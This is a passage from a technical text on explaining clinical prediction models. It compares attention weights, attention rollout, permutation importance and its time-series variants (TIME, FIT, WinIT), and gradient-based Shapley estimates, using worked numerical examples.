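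In the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when one word is deleted. Attention often disagreed with both, although they agreed fairly well with each other. Attention agreed with them more in two medical datasets, on adverse drug reactions and diabetes, where a few words were enough to predict the answer. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that large numbers of irrelevant words could have added noise to the comparison, but argue that this noise should also have hidden the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

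In the second test, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention. They first shuffled the weights at random among the words. Then they searched for an adversarial pattern, which had to differ as much as possible from the original while keeping the prediction within a small margin. They often found a very different pattern that gave practically the same prediction, but such patterns were hard to find for the diabetes data.

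Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated these tests on hospital notes in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. Their models used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. They also used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications of hip or knee surgery. The team compared attention with gradients using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For recurrent networks, the average tau ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 across tasks and outcomes. A value of 0.34, typical for the mortality task, means that attention and gradients put about two-thirds of word pairs in the same order.

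For a simpler network that processed each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. A recurrent network's vector for one word also contains information from its neighbours, and these averages fit the idea that this mixing is part of the problem. But shuffled and adversarial attention weights left most predictions unchanged in the simpler network too. In one example, the adversarial weights moved a predicted probability only from 0.694 to 0.699.

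Jain and colleagues then replaced the attention weights with ones derived from a logistic regression, a much simpler model that had learned a fixed score for each word. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not. On the mortality task, the recurrent network had an AUC of 0.74 without attention, 0.83 with it, and 0.80 when the replacement weights were swapped in after training. The attention layer helped, but a different set of weights did nearly as well. Because the mortality notes averaged about 3,900 tokens, many words may have provided similar evidence.

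Serrano and Smith (2019) modified attention weights to see which of them affected a model's decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* summarizes their finding that high weights often failed to identify the internal vectors that mattered most. Changing the weights is a more direct test than comparing them with gradients, because it doesn't assume that another explanation method is correct.

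### What a fair alternative requires

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines explanation. They also argued that a test has to take the whole model into account, because a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. They point out that Jain and Wallace computed a separate adversarial pattern for each document, so each search could exploit the details of one document, and nothing showed that a single trained model could produce all those patterns.

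By this standard, a fair alternative must come from a model that makes the same predictions across a dataset while consistently attending to different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train such models and found alternative weights in some cases, which suggests that attention is not always faithful. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to extend the method from classification to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training did not produce different attention patterns.

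They also proposed a test that doesn't depend on finding an alternative. It imposes a trained model's attention weights on a simple network that processes words without their context. If the weights help the simple network classify, they contain information about which words are useful for the task, beyond their role in the original model.

A second explanation for a forecast does not refute the first. Even if attention to hour 21 could also have produced our patient's 31% risk, the model may still have used hour 20.

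This is a good reply to the claim that an explanation must be the only one possible, but a weaker one if a faithful explanation has to report what the output depends on. If a model's predictions stay the same when its attention weights are shuffled, the predictions do not depend on the differences between those weights, so an input with a weight of 0.4 is not necessarily twice as important as one with a weight of 0.2. The shuffling experiments provide good evidence of this for recurrent text models. They do not show that those models did not use the words with high weights, because other words may have supplied the same information.

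### Rollout, norms and gradients

Several methods correct raw attention maps, and each repairs different defects. Norm-based weighting corrects for the size of the values by replacing the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that token $j$ adds to the output, $\lVert a_{ij}\,T_j\rVert$, where $T_j$ is that token's row of $T$. For the two hours with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.09 and 1.0, so the second hour correctly ranks first. But a length is never negative, so the sign is still missing. Two long vectors may also cancel each other out, or point in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

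Attention rollout, introduced by Abnar and Zuidema in 2020, deals with mixing across layers and the residual connection. It averages the heads in each layer to get a map $A^{(l)}$, then averages that map with the identity matrix $I$, which represents each token passing through unchanged. Multiplying the layers together traces attention back to the original inputs:

$$R=\tfrac12\big(A^{(L)}+I\big)\cdots\tfrac12\big(A^{(2)}+I\big)\,\tfrac12\big(A^{(1)}+I\big)$$

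Suppose that in a two-layer model, the last hour gives hour 30 a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and hour 30 gives hour 6 a weight of 0.6 in the first. After halving each weight, the path from hour 6 through hour 30 to the last hour adds 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 to the score for hour 6. A raw second-layer map would not show this path.

Rollout assumes that the residual connection always carries half the information, which may be far from true. It also ignores the values, the feed-forward networks and the final output. If a model forecasts both heart rate and lactate from the same final token, rollout gives the same explanation for both forecasts.

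Gradient-weighted attention makes the attention map specific to a particular output $y$ by multiplying each weight by the gradient $\partial y/\partial a_{ij}$, which measures how fast the output would change if that weight alone increased. When the output is the sum of weights times values, as in the two-hour example, the gradient for each weight is the token's value, so the products, 0.09 and 1.0, are the exact contributions. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on how later layers respond, so a vector that has little effect on their output gets a low score.

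The method of Chefer and colleagues sets negative products to zero, averages the heads, and combines the layers by starting with $R=I$ and repeating

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(l)}R,\qquad \bar A^{(l)}=\frac1H\sum_h\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(l)}_h}\odot A^{(l)}_h\Big)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. This corrects for values, layers and the choice of output, and includes the residual connection in a simple form. But setting negative products to zero throws away some of the sign information that the gradient supplied. If a steady blood pressure lowered our patient's predicted risk, its contribution could vanish from the map. This is especially awkward for a forecast, since a reading that pulls the predicted heart rate down matters as much as one that pushes it up.

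A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes around the current weights. This gradient is taken with respect to the attention weights, so it leaves out how a measurement affects the queries and keys that produced them. If a high lactate mainly redirects attention to other variables, its effect may be attributed to those variables.

### Attention and Shapley values in language transformers

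Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, updated the comparison using BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and the topics of news articles (AG News). Each method ranked the words in a text by importance. They then hid the top-ranked words and measured how far the model's output for the class fell, averaging over cut-offs of up to half the words. A larger fall means that the output depended more on the top-ranked words.

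| Ranking method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

SHAP, a widely used program, estimates Shapley values by hiding words and rerunning the model. Both attention rankings in the table use only the attention paid by the special token BERT uses for classification, averaged over layers and heads. Eggen and colleagues also present these rankings as Shapley values, but they acknowledge that the Shapley formula only rescales the scores in this version. The table therefore compares raw attention, attention multiplied by positive gradients, and Shapley values of the model's actual output.

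Raw attention did better than chance on all three datasets, so it contained some information about what the output depended on. Adding gradients increased the fall by 66 to 77%. The choice of weights also mattered a great deal. An existing gradient-weighted method that adds up attention from every token scored 0.115 on IMDb, less than half the score of the version that uses only the classification token's attention.

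SHAP had an advantage in this test because it hides words to compute its scores, and the test hides words to evaluate them. Gradient-weighted attention still beat SHAP on IMDb, although SHAP did better there when the team kept only the top-ranked words and measured how well they preserved the original output. Eggen and colleagues argue that such tests may undervalue attention, which could show how information moves inside a model without identifying what drives the output. That may be a good reason to study attention, but it does not support using an attention map to tell a doctor which measurements a prediction depends on.

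The paper's experiments on images test whether attention improves a measure of the model's sensitivity to concepts such as stripes in pictures of zebras. Despite the paper's title, they don't compare attention with Shapley values. All the evidence in the table comes from text classification.

### A masking test on clinical forecasts

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, tested attention in a model that forecasts the next measurements of patients in intensive care. For each variable, the model keeps the latest value, the time since it was measured and its recent slope. One attention mechanism combines the latest values across variables, and a second combines the slopes. Each has one layer and one head, with one token per variable, so the attention maps avoid mixing across layers and heads.

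The model adds the two attention results to the latest value of the variable it is forecasting:

$$\hat y=x+\hat y_{\text{recent}}+\hat y_{\text{slope}}$$

In one case, a patient's latest lactate was 16.96 mmol/L and the model forecast 21.33. The latest value bypassed attention and was added directly to the forecast, making up about 80% of it. Attention to recent values added 4.13 and attention to slopes added 0.24. Bicarbonate had the largest attention weight (0.22), followed by lactate (0.17), but the weights could explain at most the 4.37 mmol/L that attention added.

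Joshi and Hauskrecht interpret the bicarbonate weight as evidence of clinically sensible behaviour, since bicarbonate buffers the acid that builds up with lactate. But their equations don't use measured values to compute the attention weights. The weights depend on which variable the model is forecasting, how long ago each variable was measured, how far ahead the forecast is, and whether earlier measurements exist. A patient with a lactate of 2, measured at the same times, would have the same map. The weight may reflect a relationship the model learned across many patients, but this patient's dangerously high lactate can't have affected it.

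Joshi and Hauskrecht tested faithfulness on Physionet, a set of intensive care records with 37 variables. For each forecast, they set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero in both attention mechanisms and rescaled the others to add up to 1. They then did the same with the three least attended. Masking the top three raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), a large increase given that the unaltered model's error on the benchmark was about 0.0023. Masking the bottom three changed the error by only −0.00001. They conclude that the weights are "indeed faithful to prediction".

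The result shows that this model's accuracy depends on the group of variables with the highest weights, and hardly on attention to those with the lowest. This is stronger evidence than clinical plausibility, and it comes from real clinical forecasts. The size of the effect varied widely. Masking the top three variables raised the error more than a hundredfold for oxygen saturation, but by only 19% for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

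However, the test is biased towards this result. If a layer drops token $j$ and rescales the remaining weights, its output changes by

$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(z-v_j)$$

An attention layer multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and sums the results, so dropping a token with a weight of 0.001 will barely change the output unless its value vector is extremely large. Attention maps with a few large weights and many tiny ones will therefore usually pass a test that drops low-weight tokens.

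The two-hour example shows how misleading this can be. Dropping the hour with a weight of 0.9 changes the output from 1.09 to 10, mostly because the other hour's weight rises from 0.1 to 1. Dropping the hour with a weight of 0.1 changes the output only to 0.1. The test would therefore rank the hour with the larger weight higher, even though it contributed just 0.09 of the original 1.09.

Joshi and Hauskrecht didn't mask three variables at random, or three chosen by another method such as norm-based weighting, so it is unclear whether the attention ranking is better than a reasonable alternative. The test also doesn't assess the order within the top three or among the variables in between, and an average over all forecasts doesn't show whether any one patient's map is right. Some of the extra error may come from running the model with weights that didn't occur in training. Eggen and colleagues,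 citing Wiegreffe and Pinter, raise this objection to altering attention without retraining.

A variable can still affect the forecast when attention to it is masked. For example, when the model forecasts lactate with attention to lactate masked, it still adds the previous lactate value at the end. To measure how much a forecast depends on bicarbonate, an analyst would have to change the bicarbonate reading and rerun the model. The resulting change in the lactate forecast would be unusually easy to interpret, because in this model the bicarbonate reading affects that forecast only through its value vector and slope.

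## What permutation importance measures when patient measurements are correlated

Permutation importance shuffles one input, such as bicarbonate, among the patients in a dataset, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and measures how much the model's error rises. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way for a transformer as for any other model. Its scores are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, as most bedside measurements are. The other measurements may then supply nearly the same information as the shuffled one, and a patient's new value may contradict them.

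### The rise in error

Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced permutation importance for a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the examples and can be tested on the rest. The algorithm shuffles one variable's values among those left-out examples, runs them down the tree and records its votes. After repeating this for every tree, it calculates how often the majority vote is wrong and reports the percentage increase over the error rate without shuffling. According to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and a colleague later abandoned error counts as too volatile when there are many variables. They recommended measuring how far the probability of the correct class exceeds that of the most probable other class.

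Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defined the measure for any fixed model $f$. Let $X_1$ be the input under test, $X_2$ all the other inputs, $Y$ the outcome and $L$ a measure of error. Draw two patients, $a$ and $b$, at random, and give $b$ the first patient's value of $X_1$:

$$e_{\text{orig}}=\mathbb E\,L\big(Y,f(X_1,X_2)\big),\qquad e_{\text{switch}}=\mathbb E\,L\big(Y^{(b)},f(X_1^{(a)},X_2^{(b)})\big)$$

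Their measure, model reliance, is the ratio $e_{\text{switch}}/e_{\text{orig}}$. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, and 1 means it stays the same. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model has the direction of an effect wrong. Many analysts report the difference $e_{\text{switch}}-e_{\text{orig}}$ instead, as the examples below do. Because shuffling is random, *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for these measures, recommends repeating it and averaging the results.

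A forecast has a separate error for each horizon, so each horizon can have its own ranking.

### Why the ranking does not explain one patient's forecast

The score is an average over patients. Suppose 5% of patients receive noradrenaline and the model relies heavily on that input for them. If the input is recorded only as yes or no, shuffling changes it in only 9.5% of records, because most patients swap one "no" for another. The drug could therefore rank low even if it is the main influence on the forecast for our pneumonia patient. We also can't calculate the rise in error for her current forecast until we know the outcome.

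Some software uses the name "feature permutation" for a different calculation, which shuffles an input within a batch of patients and reports how much each patient's output changes. This gives a number for each patient, but the number depends on who else is in the batch. If a patient's lactate value is replaced with a similar one from another patient, the output will barely change, and in a batch of one it can't change at all. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) uses a steadier version as a comparison method, replacing a reading with random draws from all recorded values of that variable and measuring the change in the prediction. *FORTE* (2026), which describes software used at Pinterest, shuffles within batches but measures the loss of model quality instead of the change in each output.

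The error-based and output-based scores can disagree about whether a model uses an input at all. Suppose a model has accidentally learned to add 0.3 times the patient's standardized bed number to its forecast, and bed numbers are unrelated to the outcome. Shuffling the bed numbers changes nearly every forecast, but the average error on new patients stays the same because one irrelevant number replaces another. Permutation importance, the error-based score, is therefore zero even though the forecast depends on bed number, so it is unfaithful in this case while the output-based score is not.

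### A worked example with two correlated inputs

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be a patient's heart rates at two neighbouring hours, each standardized to variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The outcome is $y=0.5x_1+0.5x_2+\text{noise}$, and the model has learned the correct formula, $f=0.5x_1+0.5x_2$.

If the analyst shuffles $x_1$ alone, each patient gets an unrelated value $x_1'$, and the prediction changes by $0.5(x_1'-x_1)$. The noise has nothing to do with this change, so the mean squared error rises by

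$$0.25\;\mathbb E(x_1'-x_1)^2=0.25\times 2=0.5$$

The correlation does not appear in this calculation, so the score would still be 0.5 if the two inputs were independent. By symmetry, shuffling $x_2$ alone also gives 0.5.

Now suppose the analyst shuffles both inputs together, so that each patient receives another patient's pair. This amounts to swapping whole predictions between patients, and the error rises by twice the variance of $f$:

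$$2\,(0.25+0.25+2\times0.25\times0.95)=1.95$$

This is almost double the sum of the two separate scores. When the analyst shuffles only one heart rate, the model can still estimate its original value from the other, but it can't when both are shuffled. The analyst has to apply the same shuffle to both, because shuffling each separately would produce mismatched pairs and a rise of only 1.475.

A third possibility is conditional replacement, which draws the new $x_1'$ from the values that patients with the same $x_2$ tend to have. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the variance of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $1-0.95^2=0.0975$, and the rise is

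$$0.25\times2\times(1-0.95^2)=0.5\,(1-0.95^2)\approx0.049$$

The analyst could also delete $x_1$ and train a new model, which would predict $0.975x_2$. Its error would be about 0.024 higher than the original model's, exactly half the conditional score.

| What the analyst does | Rise in squared error | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles $x_1$ alone | 0.5 | How strongly this model responds to $x_1$, including in unrealistic records |
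| Shuffles $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair | 1.95 | How much this model relies on the two together |
| Replaces $x_1$ with a value that fits $x_2$ | 0.049 | How much this model relies on what $x_1$ adds to $x_2$ |
| Deletes $x_1$ and retrains | 0.024 | How much a new model loses by not having $x_1$ |

All four numbers are correct, and the largest is about 80 times the smallest. If a chart is labeled only "importance", readers can't tell which one it shows. Even the label "conditional importance" leaves the scale unclear, because *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a factor of one half in its definition, which would make the conditional score 0.024 here.

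The conditional score could mislead a reader who looked at one hour at a time. Each heart rate scores only 0.049, so neither seems to matter much, yet the model uses no other inputs. If the two heart rates were identical, both conditional scores would be zero.

Breiman had already noticed that shuffling and retraining can disagree about a variable's importance. In a diabetes dataset, variable 8 ranked second when he shuffled one variable at a time. A forest that used only variable 2, the top-ranked variable, had an error of 29.7%, but adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%. Adding variable 6 instead, which ranked lower than variable 8, reduced it to 26.4%. He attributed this to variables 2 and 8 carrying some of the same information.

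The example also shows that a measurement's score can differ greatly between models that predict about equally well. The retrained model is nearly as accurate as the original but ignores $x_1$, so shuffling $x_1$ would not change its error. Shuffling $x_2$ would raise its error by about 1.9. A third model could ignore $x_2$ and rely on $x_1$ instead. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores across all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. For $x_1$, that range would run from zero to about 1.9. The range describes the prediction problem better than one score does, but a doctor who wants to know what the hospital's installed model depends on still needs that model's score. Fisher and colleagues also describe computing the range for neural networks as an open problem.

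### Blood pressures that no patient could have

Mean arterial pressure is roughly a third of the systolic pressure plus two-thirds of the diastolic, so a patient with a blood pressure of 120/60 has a mean of about 80. Many clinical models receive all three pressures, including the mortality model that Tonekaboni and colleagues studied.

If an analyst shuffles the mean alone, this patient might receive a value of 50 from someone in shock. Her record would then show an average pressure below her lowest pressure, which is impossible. Apart from recording errors, the training data contained no such records, so the model was never trained to give a sensible output for them. Inputs like this are called off-manifold.

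The effect on the score can be huge. Imagine that a forecasting model includes the term

$$5\times\Big(\text{mean}-\frac{\text{systolic}+2\times\text{diastolic}}{3}\Big)$$

For real patients the bracket is close to zero, so deleting the whole term would barely change their forecasts. For the patient with the borrowed mean of 50, the bracket is −30 and the forecast moves by 150. Mean pressure could therefore easily rank first in permutation importance.

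Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues found a similar problem in a regression model of Boston house prices (*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, 2026). Shuffling a land-zoning variable raised the mean squared error by about 220, which made the model far worse than guessing the average price every time, since the variance of the prices was only 84. When they restricted the new values to ones that fitted the other variables, the increase fell to 0.72. A different way of generating realistic values gave 54, so the correction depended heavily on the method. Shuffling also inflated the top scores of a neural network trained on the same data, but it had much less effect on a random forest. The effect of shuffling therefore depends on the model, and none of these models was a transformer.

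### Extrapolation, and a defence of the simple shuffle

Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019, later revised with Zhou) blames such results on extrapolation, where the model predicts in regions with little or no training data. In their example, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes sex produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

One simulation used ten inputs and a known linear formula. The first five inputs had equal coefficients of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 examples, permutation importance in random forests and small neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and frequently above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. With a linear model trained on the same data, the order was correct. So correlation distorted the ranking only when the model was also flexible enough to behave differently on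 inputs far from the training data.

In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on $x_1$ and not on $x_2$, again with a correlation of 0.9. The real points lay along a diagonal, but the shuffled ones filled the whole square. In the corners without real points, the random forest's predictions varied with $x_2$, because each tree based its prediction on whichever part of the diagonal its splits had grouped with that corner. Shuffling therefore overstated the importance of $x_2$ as a predictor. When Hooker and Mentch instead trained 100 neural networks on the same kind of data, the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the diagonal than on it.

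There is a good reply to this criticism. The random forest did respond to $x_2$, even though the outcome did not, and an explanation of the forest should perhaps say so. Borgonovo and colleagues, who reject unrestricted shuffling, nonetheless cite a result that supports the reply. Define the index

$$\tau_1'=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big(f(x_1',x_2)-f(x_1,x_2)\big)^2$$

where $x_1'$ comes from an unrestricted shuffle. This index is zero if and only if the model does not depend on $x_1$. A conditional score has no such guarantee, as the identical heart rates show.

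However, the guarantee applies to changes in the output, and most permutation rankings use changes in error. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the rise in squared error equals $2\tau_1'$ when the model predicts perfectly. This equality also holds for the imperfect model of the two heart rates, because its errors are pure noise, but it fails for the model that uses bed numbers, because part of that model's error comes from the bed number.

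Even where the guarantee applies, the index does not show whether the model depends on an input for realistic patient records or only for impossible ones. Both matter to an engineer worried about a slipped pressure sensor, because a faulty sensor can produce impossible combinations of measurements. But a doctor asking what a forecast depended on is usually looking at a realistic record, and a high score that comes from impossible records could mislead her.

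Neither kind of shuffle measures whether a variable is associated with the outcome. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives examples of variables that are associated with the outcome but have zero permutation importance, and of variables that have nonzero importance but are not associated with the outcome on their own.

### Shuffling a patient's history

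An analyst can shuffle a clinical time series in several ways. Replacing a single reading leaves its neighbours in place, so our patient's heart rate might run 117, 72, 116 over three hours. The forecast may barely change, because the neighbouring hours supply most of the same information, or it may shift in response to a sudden drop that never happened.

Adding up the scores of single readings can badly understate a variable's role. Suppose a model's forecast is the average of 48 standardized heart rates that are almost perfectly correlated. Shuffling one of them raises the squared error by only $2/48^2$, or about 0.0009, so the 48 scores add up to about 0.04. Shuffling the whole history as a block raises the error by about 2, which is 48 times that sum.

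Replacing a patient's whole heart rate history with another patient's keeps the series smooth, but the new history may not match her breathing rate or temperature. Replacing only a window, such as the last 12 hours, can also create a jump where the window begins. A fourth option is to shuffle the order of her own readings, which preserves their average but destroys any trend. Falling lactate results of 3.8, 2.9 and 2.1 might then appear to rise. The shuffled series will usually be more jagged than a real one, so the increase in error may partly reflect the model's response to jaggedness.

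Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, combined the last three options in a method called TIME. For variable $j$ and a window from hour $k_1$ to hour $k_2$, the importance score is the average rise in error:

$$I(j,[k_1,k_2])=\operatorname*{mean}_{\pi,\,i}\Big[L\big(y_i,f(X_i^{\,j,[k_1,k_2]\leftarrow\pi(i)})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $X_i$ is patient $i$'s record, $\pi$ is a random shuffle, and the arrow means that the window's values come from patient $\pi(i)$. The method then works as follows:

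1. Shuffle the variable's whole history across patients many times. If $m$ of $P$ shuffles give an average error no higher than the original, the p-value is $(m+1)/(P+1)$.
2. If the variable passes this test, find the longest stretch at the start of the record, and then at the end, that can be shuffled with little effect. In the clinical analysis, each stretch had to score below 5% of the whole history's score. The hours in between form the important window.
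3. Test that window by shuffling it across patients.
4. If it passes, shuffle the order of the hours within the window to test whether the model uses their sequence.

TIME also corrects for the number of tests, aiming to keep the share of false discoveries at 10%.

Sood and Craven first tested TIME on 100 artificial classification models with ten variables, five of them relevant. TIME found 93% of the relevant variables, and on average 3.7% of the variables it reported were irrelevant. Ordinary permutation of single time steps found 84%, and 16% of the variables it reported were irrelevant, even though the researchers had specified how many it should return. But in these tests each relevant variable influenced the model over one continuous window, as TIME assumes. If a model used a variable's values at hours 2 and 40 but none in between, TIME would report one long window.

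They then applied TIME to an LSTM trained on the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark, with 76 inputs over 48 hours. TIME identified 31 inputs as important, nearly always in the later part of the stay, and the order of values mattered for some of them. To check the selection, the team retrained the model on only those inputs and windows. The AUC fell only from 0.838 to 0.835, compared with an average of 0.801 for 31 inputs and windows chosen at random.

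This shows that the selected inputs contain most of the information needed to predict death, but the retrained LSTM could use them differently from the original. The check also did not separate TIME from competing methods very well. Single-step permutation reached 0.837, although it needed 225 windows, while TIME used 31.

TIME can also shuffle lactate without its "measured" flag, so a carried-forward value may appear in the record as a new measurement. Sood and Craven acknowledge that unrealistic inputs can inflate the scores of correlated variables, and suggest shuffling related variables together. Shuffling each value with its flag would be a sensible first step, though the joint score would no longer separate the importance of a test's result from that of the decision to order it.

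### Replacing readings with plausible ones

Conditional replacement is meant to keep the altered record realistic. For mean arterial pressure, an analyst could first predict the mean from the systolic and diastolic pressures, then shuffle only the prediction errors. If the formula predicts 80 for our patient and the shuffle gives her an error of −3, her new mean is 77, which is possible. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the real data, and they reduce the problem by first transforming each variable so that its values follow a bell curve. They prove that the new records then follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between variables has a form called a Gaussian copula. Data on a drug that most patients never receive would be hard to fit into that form.

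In a time series, a plausible replacement also has to fit the patient's past. Tonekaboni and colleagues train a second neural network, called a generator, to predict the range of values each variable could take next. Their method, FIT, explains why a model's prediction changed between one hour and the next. To score lactate at hour $t$, it keeps the new lactate value and replaces all the other new readings with draws from the generator, which takes account of both the patient's history and the lactate. It runs the model on each version and averages the predictions. The score is

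$$I=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{lactate}}\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the prediction with all the new readings, $p_{t-1}$ is the prediction from the hour before, and $p_{\text{lactate}}$ is the average prediction with only the new lactate known. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the predicted risk rose from 20% to 31%, and lactate alone gives an average of 29%, the two terms are about 0.034 and 0.001. Lactate then accounts for nearly all of the shift.

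Unlike permutation, which replaces one reading, FIT keeps one reading and replaces all the others with values drawn from a generator. Suppose the model uses only heart rate, which is strongly correlated with lactate. Given a high lactate, the generator will draw high heart rates, and the model's average prediction will move close to its prediction from the actual readings. Lactate then gets a positive score although the model never uses it. The score correctly measures how much lactate reveals about the prediction, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how much the prediction depends on lactate.

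*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) presents WinIT, which replaces one variable, keeps the others, and allows for readings that affect predictions several hours later. To score heart rate at hour 20 for the prediction at hour 24, WinIT measures how much the prediction changes when it replaces heart rate from hours 20 to 24, then subtracts the change when it replaces only hours 21 to 24. If the predicted risk moves by 8 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second, hour 20 gets the remaining 5. The final score for hour 20 averages these differences over the predictions in a window that starts at that hour. Since WinIT alters only heart rate, heart rate would score zero if the model ignored it.

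But WinIT's generator uses only the values before the replaced stretch, not the other variables' readings during it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120/70, with a mean of 87, and then drops to 80/45. If WinIT replaces the mean from that hour on, its generator will probably draw something near 87, which is above the new systolic pressure of 80. The record is off-manifold again, when the patient has deteriorated and the explanation matters most. FIT's generator models how the new readings vary together, so it can avoid this contradiction if it has learned the relationship well.

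The explanation now depends on a second model, which may be wrong even if the first is accurate. Tonekaboni and colleagues showed this on simulated data by replacing FIT's generator with cruder methods. With the trained generator, FIT distinguished important readings from unimportant ones with an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.53 with carried-forward values and 0.48 with mean values.

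## What gradient-based Shapley attributions measure

Permutation importance averages a model's error over many patients, whereas Shapley methods can explain a single prediction. They compare our pneumonia patient's 31% risk with a reference risk and divide the difference among her measurements, giving each a positive or negative share. Exact Shapley values would take too long to compute for her whole record, so researchers often use the model's gradients to estimate the shares. These estimates depend on the choice of reference and can differ from true Shapley values.

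### Adding inputs one at a time

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In a clinical model, the players are the inputs. An analyst starts from a reference record (the baseline), switches the inputs to the patient's own values one at a time, and notes how the output changes at each switch. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value of input $i$ is its average change over all $M!$ orders of the $M$ inputs:

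$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i^R\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i^R\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is one order of the inputs, $S_i^R$ is the set of inputs before $i$ in $R$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ have the patient's values.

Suppose the baseline record gives a risk of 4%. Switching only heart rate raises the risk to 10%, switching only lactate raises it to 14%, and switching both raises it to 31%. Heart rate adds 6 points if it comes first and 17 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11.5. Lactate adds 10 or 21, so its Shapley value is 15.5. The two values add up to 27 points, the difference between 31% and 4%.

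*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) gives an equivalent formula that sums over sets of inputs instead of orders. The formula weights the change from adding input $i$ to a set $S$ by $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!/M!$, which is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. Our patient's 336 cells have $2^{336}$ possible subsets, or about $10^{101}$, so nobody can run the model on all of them.

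### Following the slope

Integrated gradients avoid this by moving all the inputs together, in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the patient's record $x$. At each point on the way, the method measures the output's slope with respect to each input. It averages the slopes along the path and multiplies each average by the distance that the input travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

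One gradient calculation gives the slopes for all 336 cells, so a few dozen points on the path can be enough to score the whole record. If a model forecasts 12 future values for each of the patient's seven variables, a full explanation of those 84 values contains 84 × 336 = 28,224 scores.

Integrated gradients do not always equal Shapley values. For $f=x_1x_2^2$, with an input of (1,1) and a baseline of (0,0), changing either variable alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0. Changing the other variable as well raises the output to 1, so each variable has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients average the slopes along the straight path from the baseline to the input, where both variables equal $\alpha$ and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The slopes are $\alpha^2$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha^2$ for $x_2$, so the attributions are 1/3 and 2/3.

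With two inputs, the Shapley calculation uses the function only at the four corners of a square, while integrated gradients use its slopes along the diagonal. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes integrated gradients as an analogue of the Aumann-Shapley method, which economists use to divide costs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree if the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, or multiplies inputs without raising any of them to a power, as in $x_1x_2$. A transformer's softmax and feed-forward layers have neither form.

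GradientSHAP, also known as expected gradients, replaces the single baseline with many records $X'$ drawn from data:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb E_{X',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-X_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(X'+\alpha(x-X')\big)\right]$$

Millarch and colleagues used GradientExplainer for their trauma model. For each sample, the program picks a reference patient and a random point $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, uses $\alpha$ to blend the reference patient's record with that of the patient being explained, and computes the gradient at the blended record. It then averages over the samples.

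Using more baselines does not turn the gradient method's result into a Shapley value. Suppose the example has two equally likely baselines, (0,0) and (1,0). With (1,0), only $x_2$ changes, so both methods attribute the whole difference of 1 to $x_2$. Averaged over the two baselines, the gradient method gives 1/6 to $x_1$ and 5/6 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 1/4 and 3/4. More samples would reduce the random error in the gradient method's averages but would not move them towards the Shapley values.

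### Correct totals and wrong shares

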